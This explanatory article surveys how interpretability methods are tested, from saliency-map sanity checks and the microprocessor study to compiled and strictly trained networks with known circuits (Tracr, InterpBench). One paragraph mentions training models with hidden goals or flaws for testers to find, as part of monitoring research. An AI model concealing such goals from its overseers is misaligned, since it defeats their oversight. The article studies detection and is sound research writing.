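# Known mechanisms or practical tasks: two ways of testing interpretability methods

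## Why is it hard to tell whether an interpretability method works?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. When the network processes an image or a sentence, it computes further numbers, called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Engineers choose how the layers connect and how training proceeds, but they don't choose the network's mechanism, the internal steps that turn its input into its output. Training produces that mechanism without any documentation of how it works.

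An interpretability method uses a model's internals or behaviour to explain what the model computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing what they have learned and predicting how they will act in untested situations. These aims require correct explanations, but researchers disagree about how to check whether an explanation is correct. Some test a method on a system whose mechanism they already know. Others test whether the method helps more than simpler tools with a practical task, such as debugging a model.

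### What the methods claim to deliver

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input mattered to a decision. For an image classifier, the simplest version computes, for each pixel, how much the network's score for its chosen class would change if that pixel changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and pixels with large gradients appear bright. For a toy network that only computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), which is exactly how sensitive the output is to each input. Real networks have many layers, and even a correct map doesn't show what those layers do with the pixels.

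A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend probes only for generating hypotheses, which other experiments must then confirm.

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find the concepts the model itself uses. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In symbols, it approximates a list of activations h by Dz, where each column of D is one learned feature and z records how strongly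 each feature is active. Training penalises the SAE for reconstructing h badly and for using too many features at once. Researchers then label the features, usually by having a language model read the passages on which a feature is most active and describe what they have in common.

Circuit discovery aims to identify the mechanism behind a behaviour. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a much-studied example in a small two-layer language model. Given the text A B C A B, the model predicts C. Two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, produce this prediction together. One writes into each position a record of the token just before it. At the second B, the other head finds the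 position whose record matches B, which is the position of C.

Researchers find such circuits by replacing some of the network's internal values during a run, often with values from a different input, and seeing how the output changes. To measure a proposed circuit's faithfulness, they replace all the values outside it and check how well the circuit alone preserves the full model's outputs.

Steering vectors are meant to control a model more than to explain it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. To correct this, researchers write pairs of statements, one that maintains an assessment under pressure and one that abandons it. They record the activations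 for each statement, average the differences within each pair, and add the result to the model's activations at every step as it writes its answer.

### A convincing picture with no answer key

Nobody has the true explanation of an ordinary trained model, so nobody can check a method's answer against it. Instead, researchers have often looked at the output and judged whether it makes sense. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that this reliance on intuition had already produced "illusory progress" in some cases, and used saliency maps as one of their two case studies. These maps look persuasive. When a classifier is given a picture of a bird, a good-looking map highlights the outline, the eye and the beak, where a person would also look.

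In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps without needing to know the right answer. They reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the output end backwards (17 blocks in the largest model), and compared the new map with the original at each stage. In another test, they trained a network in the usual way on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise because the labels no longer had anything to do with what the images showed.

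Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer instead of from the pixels. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network the experimenters scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's maps by GradCAM's, also failed.

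Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. Both involve multiplying the gradient by the input image, so the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and a person checking the maps by eye would have noticed little wrong. But when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed importance, which counts evidence for and against the class separately, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

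A random network can produce sensible-looking maps partly because of its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional filter, which slides over the image and switches on or off at each position. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the pattern of on and off around it. This pattern is the same in all flat regions of the image but different at edges, so edges stand out whatever the filter contains. The maps from Guided Backprop closely resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model.

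The paper describes itself as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods," and it would be wrong to conclude that saliency maps as a class are worthless. Even the case against Guided Backprop is open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) pointed out that the problem could lie in the images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The map for a random network might highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and the map for a trained network might highlight it because it matters, so the two maps would agree without any fault in the method.

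Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only part of the image determined the label. In one, an image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The evidence is mostly example images compared by eye, which is a weakness given the history of judging maps this way. But because they had designed the tasks, they knew what a correct map should show, which was not known in the original experiment. They concluded that the randomisation test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to tell good methods from bad.

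### The same check on newer methods

Methods that look at a network's internals have had similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the day, they found brain regions that appeared to respond. The 2025 paper reports a similar test on a language model. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of BERT with entirely random weights and trained a probe on the activations. The probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still pick up some information about the words.

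Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger version of the check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of the same models. A language model then described each feature, and they scored the description by whether a language model could use it to pick out the words on which the feature was active. In many settings the scores for random and trained networks were similar, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance when they replaced the input with fresh noise at every word, so the scores did reflect something, probably regularities in the text. But they did not reflect a difference in what the SAEs had found. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful, whereas those from trained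 networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

Comparing a method's output with its output on a random network takes little effort and catches some errors, but it cannot show that an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the deeper problem to the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. With probes and SAEs, this happens because many different descriptions match the available data. With interventions, it can happen because the network contains several routes that can each produce the same output on their own. If researchers disable one route, another may take over, so an important component appears to have no effect.

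Even careful researchers can find it hard to tell whether an explanation is right. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain how small networks perform group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic that includes, for example, combining one rearrangement of a list with another. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023. In 2024 a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then found both incomplete and offered a broader framework that included them. The models were tiny, the task was precisely defined, and the researchers could inspect every weight.

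### Illusory insights and unimportant ones

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks distinguishes two worries about results like these. One is that an insight may be illusory, meaning that it seems to reveal how the model works but does not. Marks's main example is saliency maps, but a footnote adds that Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard professor, had told Marks of researchers who used such maps to notice that some of their images had the label written in them. Marks had not looked into the case in detail. If the account is right, the maps helped someone find a fault in a dataset, whether or not they correctly explained the model.

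The other worry is that an insight may be true but unimportant. Marks imagines discovering that, because of a rounding quirk, the language model GPT-2 represents the phrase "tough luck" with a vector 1.00001 times longer than it should be. This observation would be correct but useless. Less contrived findings can also turn out not to be useful. Neuroscience has discovered many true things, but as far as Marks knows, it hasn't produced a truth serum that works better than alcohol. Sharkey and colleagues have a related concern that interpretability research concentrated on a few well-studied networks could yield true statements about their structure but little immediate practical benefit.

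### Two kinds of test

A ground-truth test checks a method's findings against a mechanism that the testers already know. Testers usually use a known network, which is a neural network that someone has built or trained to have a particular mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues describe several ways to make one: setting the weights by hand, translating a short computer program into weights, or training a network under constraints that impose a chosen mechanism. The testers run the method as if they didn't know the mechanism, then compare its findings with the mechanism. They can also test methods on other systems, and one well-known experiment tried neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor. This kind of test most directly addresses the worry about illusion, because an explanation that doesn't match the mechanism is wrong however plausible it looks.

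A downstream-task test checks whether a method helps reach a goal that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. "Make this model more honest" is such a goal, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" is not, because only an interpretability method could meet it. The method has to beat a baseline in a fair comparison. A baseline is a simpler or standard alternative, such as prompting the model, fine-tuning it (training it a little further) or using a linear probe. When the real goal lies in the future, testers use a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. This kind of test most directly addresses the worry about unimportance. Marks thinks it is also evidence against illusion, because an illusory insight should fail when somebody tries to use it.

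Some experiments combine elements of both. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, secret or flaw, and then see whether testers can find it. Researchers often call such a model a "model organism", although Sharkey and colleagues use that term for a network that many researchers study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies. The people who plant the behaviour know what it is, but they don't necessarily know the mechanism that produces it.

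| | Ground-truth test | Downstream-task test |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A system whose mechanism the testers know in advance | A goal independent of interpretability, a way to score it, and strong baselines |
| What it measures | How closely the method's findings match the known mechanism | How much the method improves the result over the baselines |
| What it leaves unmeasured | Whether the method works on ordinary trained models, and whether its findings are of use | Whether the explanation is correct, and whether the gain carries over to other tasks |

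## What happened when neuroscientists' methods were tried on a microprocessor?

Neuroscientists studying brains, like interpretability researchers studying trained models, lack a known mechanism to check their explanations against. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Eric Jonas writes that researchers can't tell whether an analysis method will be useful until they have the data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful until they have tested the method. He and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording tried to get out of this circle by applying standard neuroscience methods to a video-game microprocessor, which people had designed and completely understood.

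The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had suggested something similar fifteen years earlier, half in jest, in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). His school mathematics teacher used to recommend trying an approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik imagined biologists repairing a broken transistor radio. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would discover that the music stops without a certain wire, which leads to the aerial, and would name the aerial the Most Important Component. The resulting catalogue would help if a part had visibly burned out, but not if several parts were out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show the problem.

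Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retold the story with brain researchers. One measures voltages across a computer, and others map the heat from its parts. Another finds a spot in the processor that responds to certain numbers and calls it a "number representation area". Another collects a hundred computers that were hit with a hammer and finds that the ones that show no picture all have a damaged video card. The researchers learn to diagnose a broken disk controller, but none can explain how a computer works. Brown concluded that neuroscience needed theories of mechanism for its experiments to test, and that more data would not supply them.

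### The experiment

Lazebnik and Brown invented their stories, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the analyses on a simulated chip. The chip was the MOS 6502, released in 1975 and used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. An earlier project had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. The simulation built from this map could run real games. Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor and wire and interfere with any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain.

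The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow to play and had no joystick, so each game only started up and ran for ten simulated seconds without a player.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. Adders in the arithmetic unit do the addition. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether the methods would lead towards this description.

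### What each analysis found

The wiring analysis used an algorithm that groups transistors by position and connections, much as a neuroscientist might sort cells into types. Around three of the registers, it separated the transistors that store values, those that mostly act as inverters, which flip a signal between on and off, and those that connect the registers to the chip's shared data wires. Jonas and Kording had already published this result in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), as a case of the algorithm recovering known structure. In 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive". The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and someone can know that a transistor serves as an inverter without knowing which calculation it belongs to, so the algorithm succeeded in sorting the parts but didn't explain the computation.

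Next came lesions, the deliberate damage that neuroscientists use to find out what a brain region is for. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each game got far enough to draw its first picture. For 1,565 transistors, the damage made no difference. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

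By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of those 186 transistors are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading". A game is a list of instructions in memory, and the same transistors carry out the instructions of every game. Suppose that a transistor is part of an adder, and that only Donkey Kong needs this adder before its first picture appears. Breaking the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but the transistor would still help with addition in any game that used the adder. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" would reflect only how the three tested games start, and it would no longer fit if a fourth game also needed the adder before its first picture.

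The tuning analysis observed the chip without damaging it. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property, such as the angle of a line that an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had curves as clear as those of real neurons, but none of the five published examples directly controls brightness. They suspected that the transistors switched on more often at some stages of the game, when the screen also happened to look different. Linear probes on language models can mislead in the same way because they also rely on correlation.

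Correlations between the transistors were no more informative. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost unrelated, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in brains and often hope that it will reveal how neurons interact. But the chip produces nearly the same statistics even though its parts interact in very simple ways, so researchers can't use the pattern to distinguish one kind of interaction from another.

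Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip to imitate local field potentials, the combined electrical signals of many neighbouring neurons. They found rhythms that differed from region to region, with a spread of frequencies much like a brain's. Some neuroscientists take such a spread as a sign that a system is poised between order and disorder, and regional rhythms as a clue to how areas communicate. On the chip, however, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and are little help in working out where information goes.

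Granger causality did somewhat better. Researchers predict a signal, Y, from its own past values, then add the past values of another signal, X. If the prediction improves, they say that X Granger-causes Y. Applied to the regional averages, the method correctly detected that the instruction decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But in Donkey Kong it also wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told the correct results from the wrong ones.

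The last analysis, dimensionality reduction, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximated their activity as a sum of six patterns, each a weighted group of transistors whose activity rises and falls together. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are true, but they explain very little about how the chip processes information. A neuroscientist would also have no list of known signals to identify the patterns. SAEs break activity down in a related way, and people who label their features face the same difficulty.

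### What the results were meant to prove

Jonas and Kording concluded that, even with unlimited data, popular methods had left them "well short" of a satisfying understanding. They thought neuroscientists would fail to understand a chip "given the approaches they are currently taking", but not that a chip is beyond analysis. They suggested experiments that isolate one computation, theories of what to look for (an adder, for instance), and methods for finding hierarchy or comparing several processors. They also proposed the chip as a standard test for new methods, since anyone can simulate it, disturb it at will and compare the findings with the known design.

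Jonas and Kording's experiment was an informal test. It had no score for understanding, and the people doing the analysis knew throughout how the chip worked. Jonas and Kording inferred that a naive analyst would conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, but nobody unfamiliar with the chip examined the data and reached that conclusion. This left them open to the charge that real neuroscientists are more careful. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some of the audience at a 2015 workshop told Jonas that the work attacked a straw man, while others said they had thought of the same idea years before.

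### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a chip, a brain can respond differently to identical situations, and its circuits can take over from damaged ones. Learning changes a brain's connections, whereas a chip can run any program without changing its hardware. Sejnowski added that a small team designed the chip to exact specifications, while evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, and he saw no reason to expect the same methods to work on both.

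Jonas and Kording accepted that brains and chips differ greatly, but argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has no random noise, only one kind of component and far fewer modules. Lazebnik had given biologists the same answer, that a method which does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. This answer is good on noise and size but weaker on the separation of hardware and software, which could make a chip harder to understand with these methods.

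A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, develops that objection. Engineers design each level of a computer so that people working on one can ignore the others. A game's programmer need not think about transistors, so there is little reason for any transistor to correspond to something in the game. In brains and neural networks, learning adjusts the low-level connections according to how well the whole system performs, and the blogger guesses that this ties the parts more closely to the outside world. As evidence, the post cites neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston, experiments that erased specific memories in animals, and language models steered by changing interpretable units. Units that merely look interpretable are poor evidence, since SAEs can find plausible features even in random networks. Erasing a chosen memory is better evidence, because an entirely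 mistaken account would be unlikely to predict the result. The objection makes it risky to assume that a method that fails on a chip will also fail on a neural network.

Brains are also more redundant than chips, but this makes brain lesions harder to interpret. Tyler Benster argues in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that brain lesions may teach us more because they tend to alter behaviour subtly, while a damaged chip either runs or crashes. But one of Benster's own examples is hard to interpret. When researchers destroyed cells in an area of the zebrafish brain that they thought important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

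Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined this problem in a small network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They first silenced one neuron or cut one connection at a time. Silencing neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. They then damaged many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average amount a part adds to the score when it joins many different sets of working parts. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important part. Lesioning parts in combination can therefore give a different answer from lesioning every part singly. Because Fakhar and Hilgetag didn't know the network's mechanism beforehand,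 the disagreement alone doesn't establish which ranking is right.

Other critics could object that the behaviours were crude, and Jonas and Kording conceded this. Their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. They used whole games because neuroscientists can rarely make a brain perform a single isolated computation.

The 2017 study also left out a promising experiment. Benster suggests setting the inputs of a few transistors and watching the outputs to learn what a logic gate does, then repeating this with adders and larger modules. Combined with the wiring diagram, this could lead to the engineer's description. The procedure depends on knowing where each module begins and ends, which neuroscientists don't know for the brain. Circuit discovery resembles Benster's procedure more than it resembles most of the 2017 analyses, so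 the chip results are stronger evidence against methods that rely on correlations or single lesions than against circuit discovery.

### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed answering the complaint about chips by testing the methods on artificial neural networks, which are more like brains. These networks are as open to inspection as a simulated chip, but their units combine weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, and they acquire their abilities through training. A network doesn't have to work like a brain, as long as it meets the assumptions of the method being tested. This rules out some methods, because most artificial networks have no natural equivalent of local field potentials and lack the random variation that neuroscientists study when they measure shared noise between neurons.

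Lindsay considers it an advantage that ordinary trained networks have no known algorithm, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and hand-made examples favour the simple mechanisms that people already expect. Lindsay would instead use follow-up experiments and grade each method on four levels. At the lowest level, the method produces nothing interpretable. At the second, it offers an intuition too vague to act on. At the third, it produces a claim clear enough to test, and at the fourth, a further experiment confirms that claim.

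Lindsay gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits despite visual noise. A method might separate the network's activity into patterns that carry the digit's identity and patterns that carry the noise. If that separation is right, removing the noise patterns should improve recognition. Lindsay also wants researchers to fix the list of methods and networks in advance and publish every result, including failures. The scheme would catch many false explanations, but an improvement in recognition would confirm only that removing those patterns helps.

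When researchers choose what a network learns, they know part of what an analysis of it should find. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new examples, and both had the same role in the layer just before the output. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in that layer's activity and the hard one for about 5%. Dimensionality reduction finds the directions of greatest variation, so its leading patterns showed the easy property clearly and the hard one barely at all. A researcher who relied on those patterns could miss half of what the network does. Jonas and Kording found the same problem on the chip, where the most conspicuous patterns were not the most informative.

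*System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) tested the methods that neuroscientists use to decide which artificial network best matches a brain. It replaced the brain recordings with activity from known networks, so the right match was certain, and found that success at identifying it was "quite variable". Both experiments had part of an answer to check against, either the properties that a network computed or the identity of the network that produced the data. Checking an account of a network's intermediate steps requires a network with a known mechanism.

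## How are networks with a known mechanism built, and what have they shown?

Researchers can be certain of a network's mechanism if they write it themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. However, compiled networks look nothing like ordinary ones. Other researchers choose an algorithm in advance and train a network to follow it. The resulting network looks more ordinary, but its mechanism is less certain.

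### Compiling a program into weights

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or symbol in its input, and its layers update these lists one after another. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers do calculations within each position. Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer.

Suppose a program must compute, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are x. For the input x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The RASP program marks each x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0. Then, for each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks.

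Tracr first builds a graph of the program's steps and works out which values each step could produce. It then translates each step using a library of hand-made parts. The marking becomes an MLP layer that acts as a lookup table, and the averaging becomes an attention head. Tracr arranges these parts in layers so that each comes after those it depends on, gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers at each position, and writes out the weights. The finished network uses 14 numbers per position, of which twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A researcher can therefore follow the calculation by reading the activations.

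Compiled networks are tidier than those produced by ordinary training. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable keeps its own dimensions even in layers that don't use it. Trained networks seem to pack many variables into shared dimensions, which researchers call superposition. RASP also can't express how language models raise or lower the probabilities of several possible next words.

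A method might do well on compiled networks only because they are tidy, so Lindner and colleagues advise treating such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a method could fail unfairly if it relies on something that real models have and compiled ones lack.

To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that shortened each position's list of numbers, and left the other weights unchanged. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as before, so the researchers no longer knew exactly how it worked. The original recorded each number's destination by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network seemed to record it as a single quantity.

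### Training a network to follow an algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, a way to control a network's mechanism during training. Researchers write down an algorithm, assign each of its steps to a part of the network, and train the network to respond to interventions as the algorithm would. The method was intended to produce networks that generalised better and were easier to interpret, not to test interpretability methods.

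An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. Researchers run the network on s and save the value of one part, P. They then run it on b, but with the saved value in place of P's own. They make the matching swap in the algorithm, giving step V the value it had on s. If P really does the job of V, the two outputs should agree. The training therefore minimises

interchange loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss( Algorithm(b, with V from s), Network(b, with P from s) )

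where Loss is any standard measure of how far apart two outputs are.

A network can give all the right answers and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes "and", which is true only when both inputs are true. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the network computes two middle values, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and outputs true if their sum is more than 1. It gets all four inputs right. In the intended algorithm, h₁ carries the first input and h₂ carries the second. If h₁ from a run on (true, false), where it is 0.45, is put into a run on (false, true), where h₂ is 0.5, the algorithm outputs true because both values now stand for true. The network outputs false because its total is only 0.95. Over all 32 possible swaps, the network matched the algorithm 81.25% of the time. One training update raised this to 100% without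 changing any of its answers when nothing is swapped.

If the interchange loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of swapping the assigned part. This guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the network.

### What the strict version prevents

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *INTERPBENCH* that interchange training never intervenes on the parts of a network that researchers haven't assigned to any step, so these parts can end up contributing to the output. Their example has the target 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is meant to be in the circuit.

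Suppose a network adds the outputs of three nodes, which compute 3x, x + 2 and −x, and only the first is meant to be in the circuit. The total is always 3x + 2, so the network makes no mistakes. It also passes every interchange test on the first node. For instance, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, replacing the first node's base value with its source value gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, which equals 3 × 4 + 2, as the algorithm requires.

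But the second node also affects the output. If it alone takes its value from the source, the total becomes 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. A list of the circuit's parts that included only the first node would be wrong, and a method that correctly detected the second node's influence would be penalized.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second term:

strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss( correct output for b, Network(b, with U from s) )

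where U is a part outside the circuit. If Loss is the squared error, the swap above costs (8 − 5)² = 9. In this network, the strictness loss reaches zero only when the second and third nodes each have the same value for every input. A third term, common to most training, penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.

The strictness loss still allows parts outside the circuit to contribute a constant, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the second node could settle at 2 and the third at 0. Swaps would never reveal that the "+ 2" was outside the circuit, because the value would be the same for every input, but setting the second node to zero would, since the output for an input of 1 would fall from 5 to 3.

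### InterpBench's networks and results

Gupta and colleagues used this training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 networks. The target algorithms for 85 of them are Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from another collection, TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2. That circuit handles indirect object identification, such as predicting that "John and Mary went shopping, and John gave an apple to" will end with "Mary".

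The main comparison used 16 of the program-based networks. Each has up to four attention heads per layer, more than the original program needs, so that some heads can be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained every network until it responded correctly to every validation-set swap, whether inside or outside the circuit.

They also tested networks trained without the strictness loss, and found that parts outside the circuit often affected the output. When the loss was used, swapping a part outside the circuit changed at most 9% of a network's outputs, and usually none.

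In one network, setting a typical part outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but they also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Replacing a part's value with its average, however, had almost no effect outside the circuits. A constant like the stray "+ 2" would explain the difference, because averaging preserves a constant while zeroing removes it.

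Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their networks were by comparing them with Tracr's originals and with networks trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. In the layer they examined for one task, their network's weights followed nearly the same distribution as the ordinary network's, whereas most of Tracr's were zero. They also ran a circuit discovery method on all three kinds of network, removed the parts it rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed as they made the method stricter. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, their networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than Tracr's did. This is good evidence that strict training produces more realistic networks than compiling does. But the ordinary networks were also tiny and did one simple task each, so the comparison can't establish that InterpBench resembles a language model.

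Gupta and colleagues scored each method on how well it separated the true connections in a circuit from the false ones. Every method has a setting that controls how many connections it includes. At each setting, they calculated the share of true connections the method had found and the share of false connections it had included. They plotted the first share against the second and used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 1 means that the method ranked every true connection above every false one, and guessing would score 0.5.

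They compared five methods:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the value on each connection and removing the connection if the output hardly changes.
- Subnetwork probing uses training to learn which nodes the network can do without.
- An edgewise version of subnetwork probing does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, which is much faster than testing each one.
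- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several steps, which makes the estimates more accurate.

ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier researchers had compared the two on a few circuits, mostly ones worked out by hand, and found no clear difference. ACDC also beat edgewise subnetwork probing and plain EAP, but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to establish that.

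The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every test. Subnetwork probing and plain EAP both depend on gradients, so they may have done badly for a reason that wouldn't apply to an ordinary model. This also weakens the claim that InterpBench is a worst case, and that methods which fail on it will fail on large language models too.

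The alternative, relying on circuits that people have worked out by hand, also has problems. When Gupta and colleagues tested the published GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, some parts outside it had larger effects than some parts inside it. Intervening on the first MLP layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the original analysis hadn't studied that layer and the standard version of the circuit leaves it out. A method that included this layer would score lower for what may be a correct finding.

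### Realism or certainty

In 2025, Zach Furman warned interpretability researchers against copying the habits of people who build more capable models, in a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *Zach Furman's Shortform*. Those people can work fast and use weak statistics because public benchmarks expose bad ideas, but interpretability researchers have no score that measures whether they have understood a network. Furman cited the microprocessor study as an example of how easily researchers can fool themselves.

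One of InterpBench's creators replied that the same study had recommended testing methods on systems with a known mechanism. With such systems, researchers no longer have to think of every way an explanation could be wrong and rule each one out, but they still have to make the known network realistic enough. InterpBench was a first attempt at this, and the creator thought people could improve it step by step and build equivalents for probes and other methods.

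Furman agreed that this research was valuable but described a dilemma. Researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they have to worry about whether the algorithm and the training are realistic. Furman thought this prevents anyone from trusting a high score on InterpBench as they might trust a high score on a test of general knowledge, but didn't think the problem was unsolvable.

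The experiments with compiled and trained networks support both sides. Lindner's group became less certain of their sorting network's mechanism when they compressed it, and the small gradients in InterpBench may be a side effect of forcing a network to implement a chosen algorithm. But strict training gave up much less realism than compiling did and kept the mechanism nearly certain, which is the kind of progress InterpBench's defender had in mind. The dilemma would matter less if researchers had several kinds of network with known mechanisms, each unrealistic in a different way, because a method that did well on all of them probably wouldn't depend on the quirks of any one kind.

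### Scoring methods on ordinary models

For realism, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test methods on four pretrained language models in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), from GPT-2 Small with 117 million weights to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, easy multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB also includes one network built like those in InterpBench, with a known circuit for indirect object identification.

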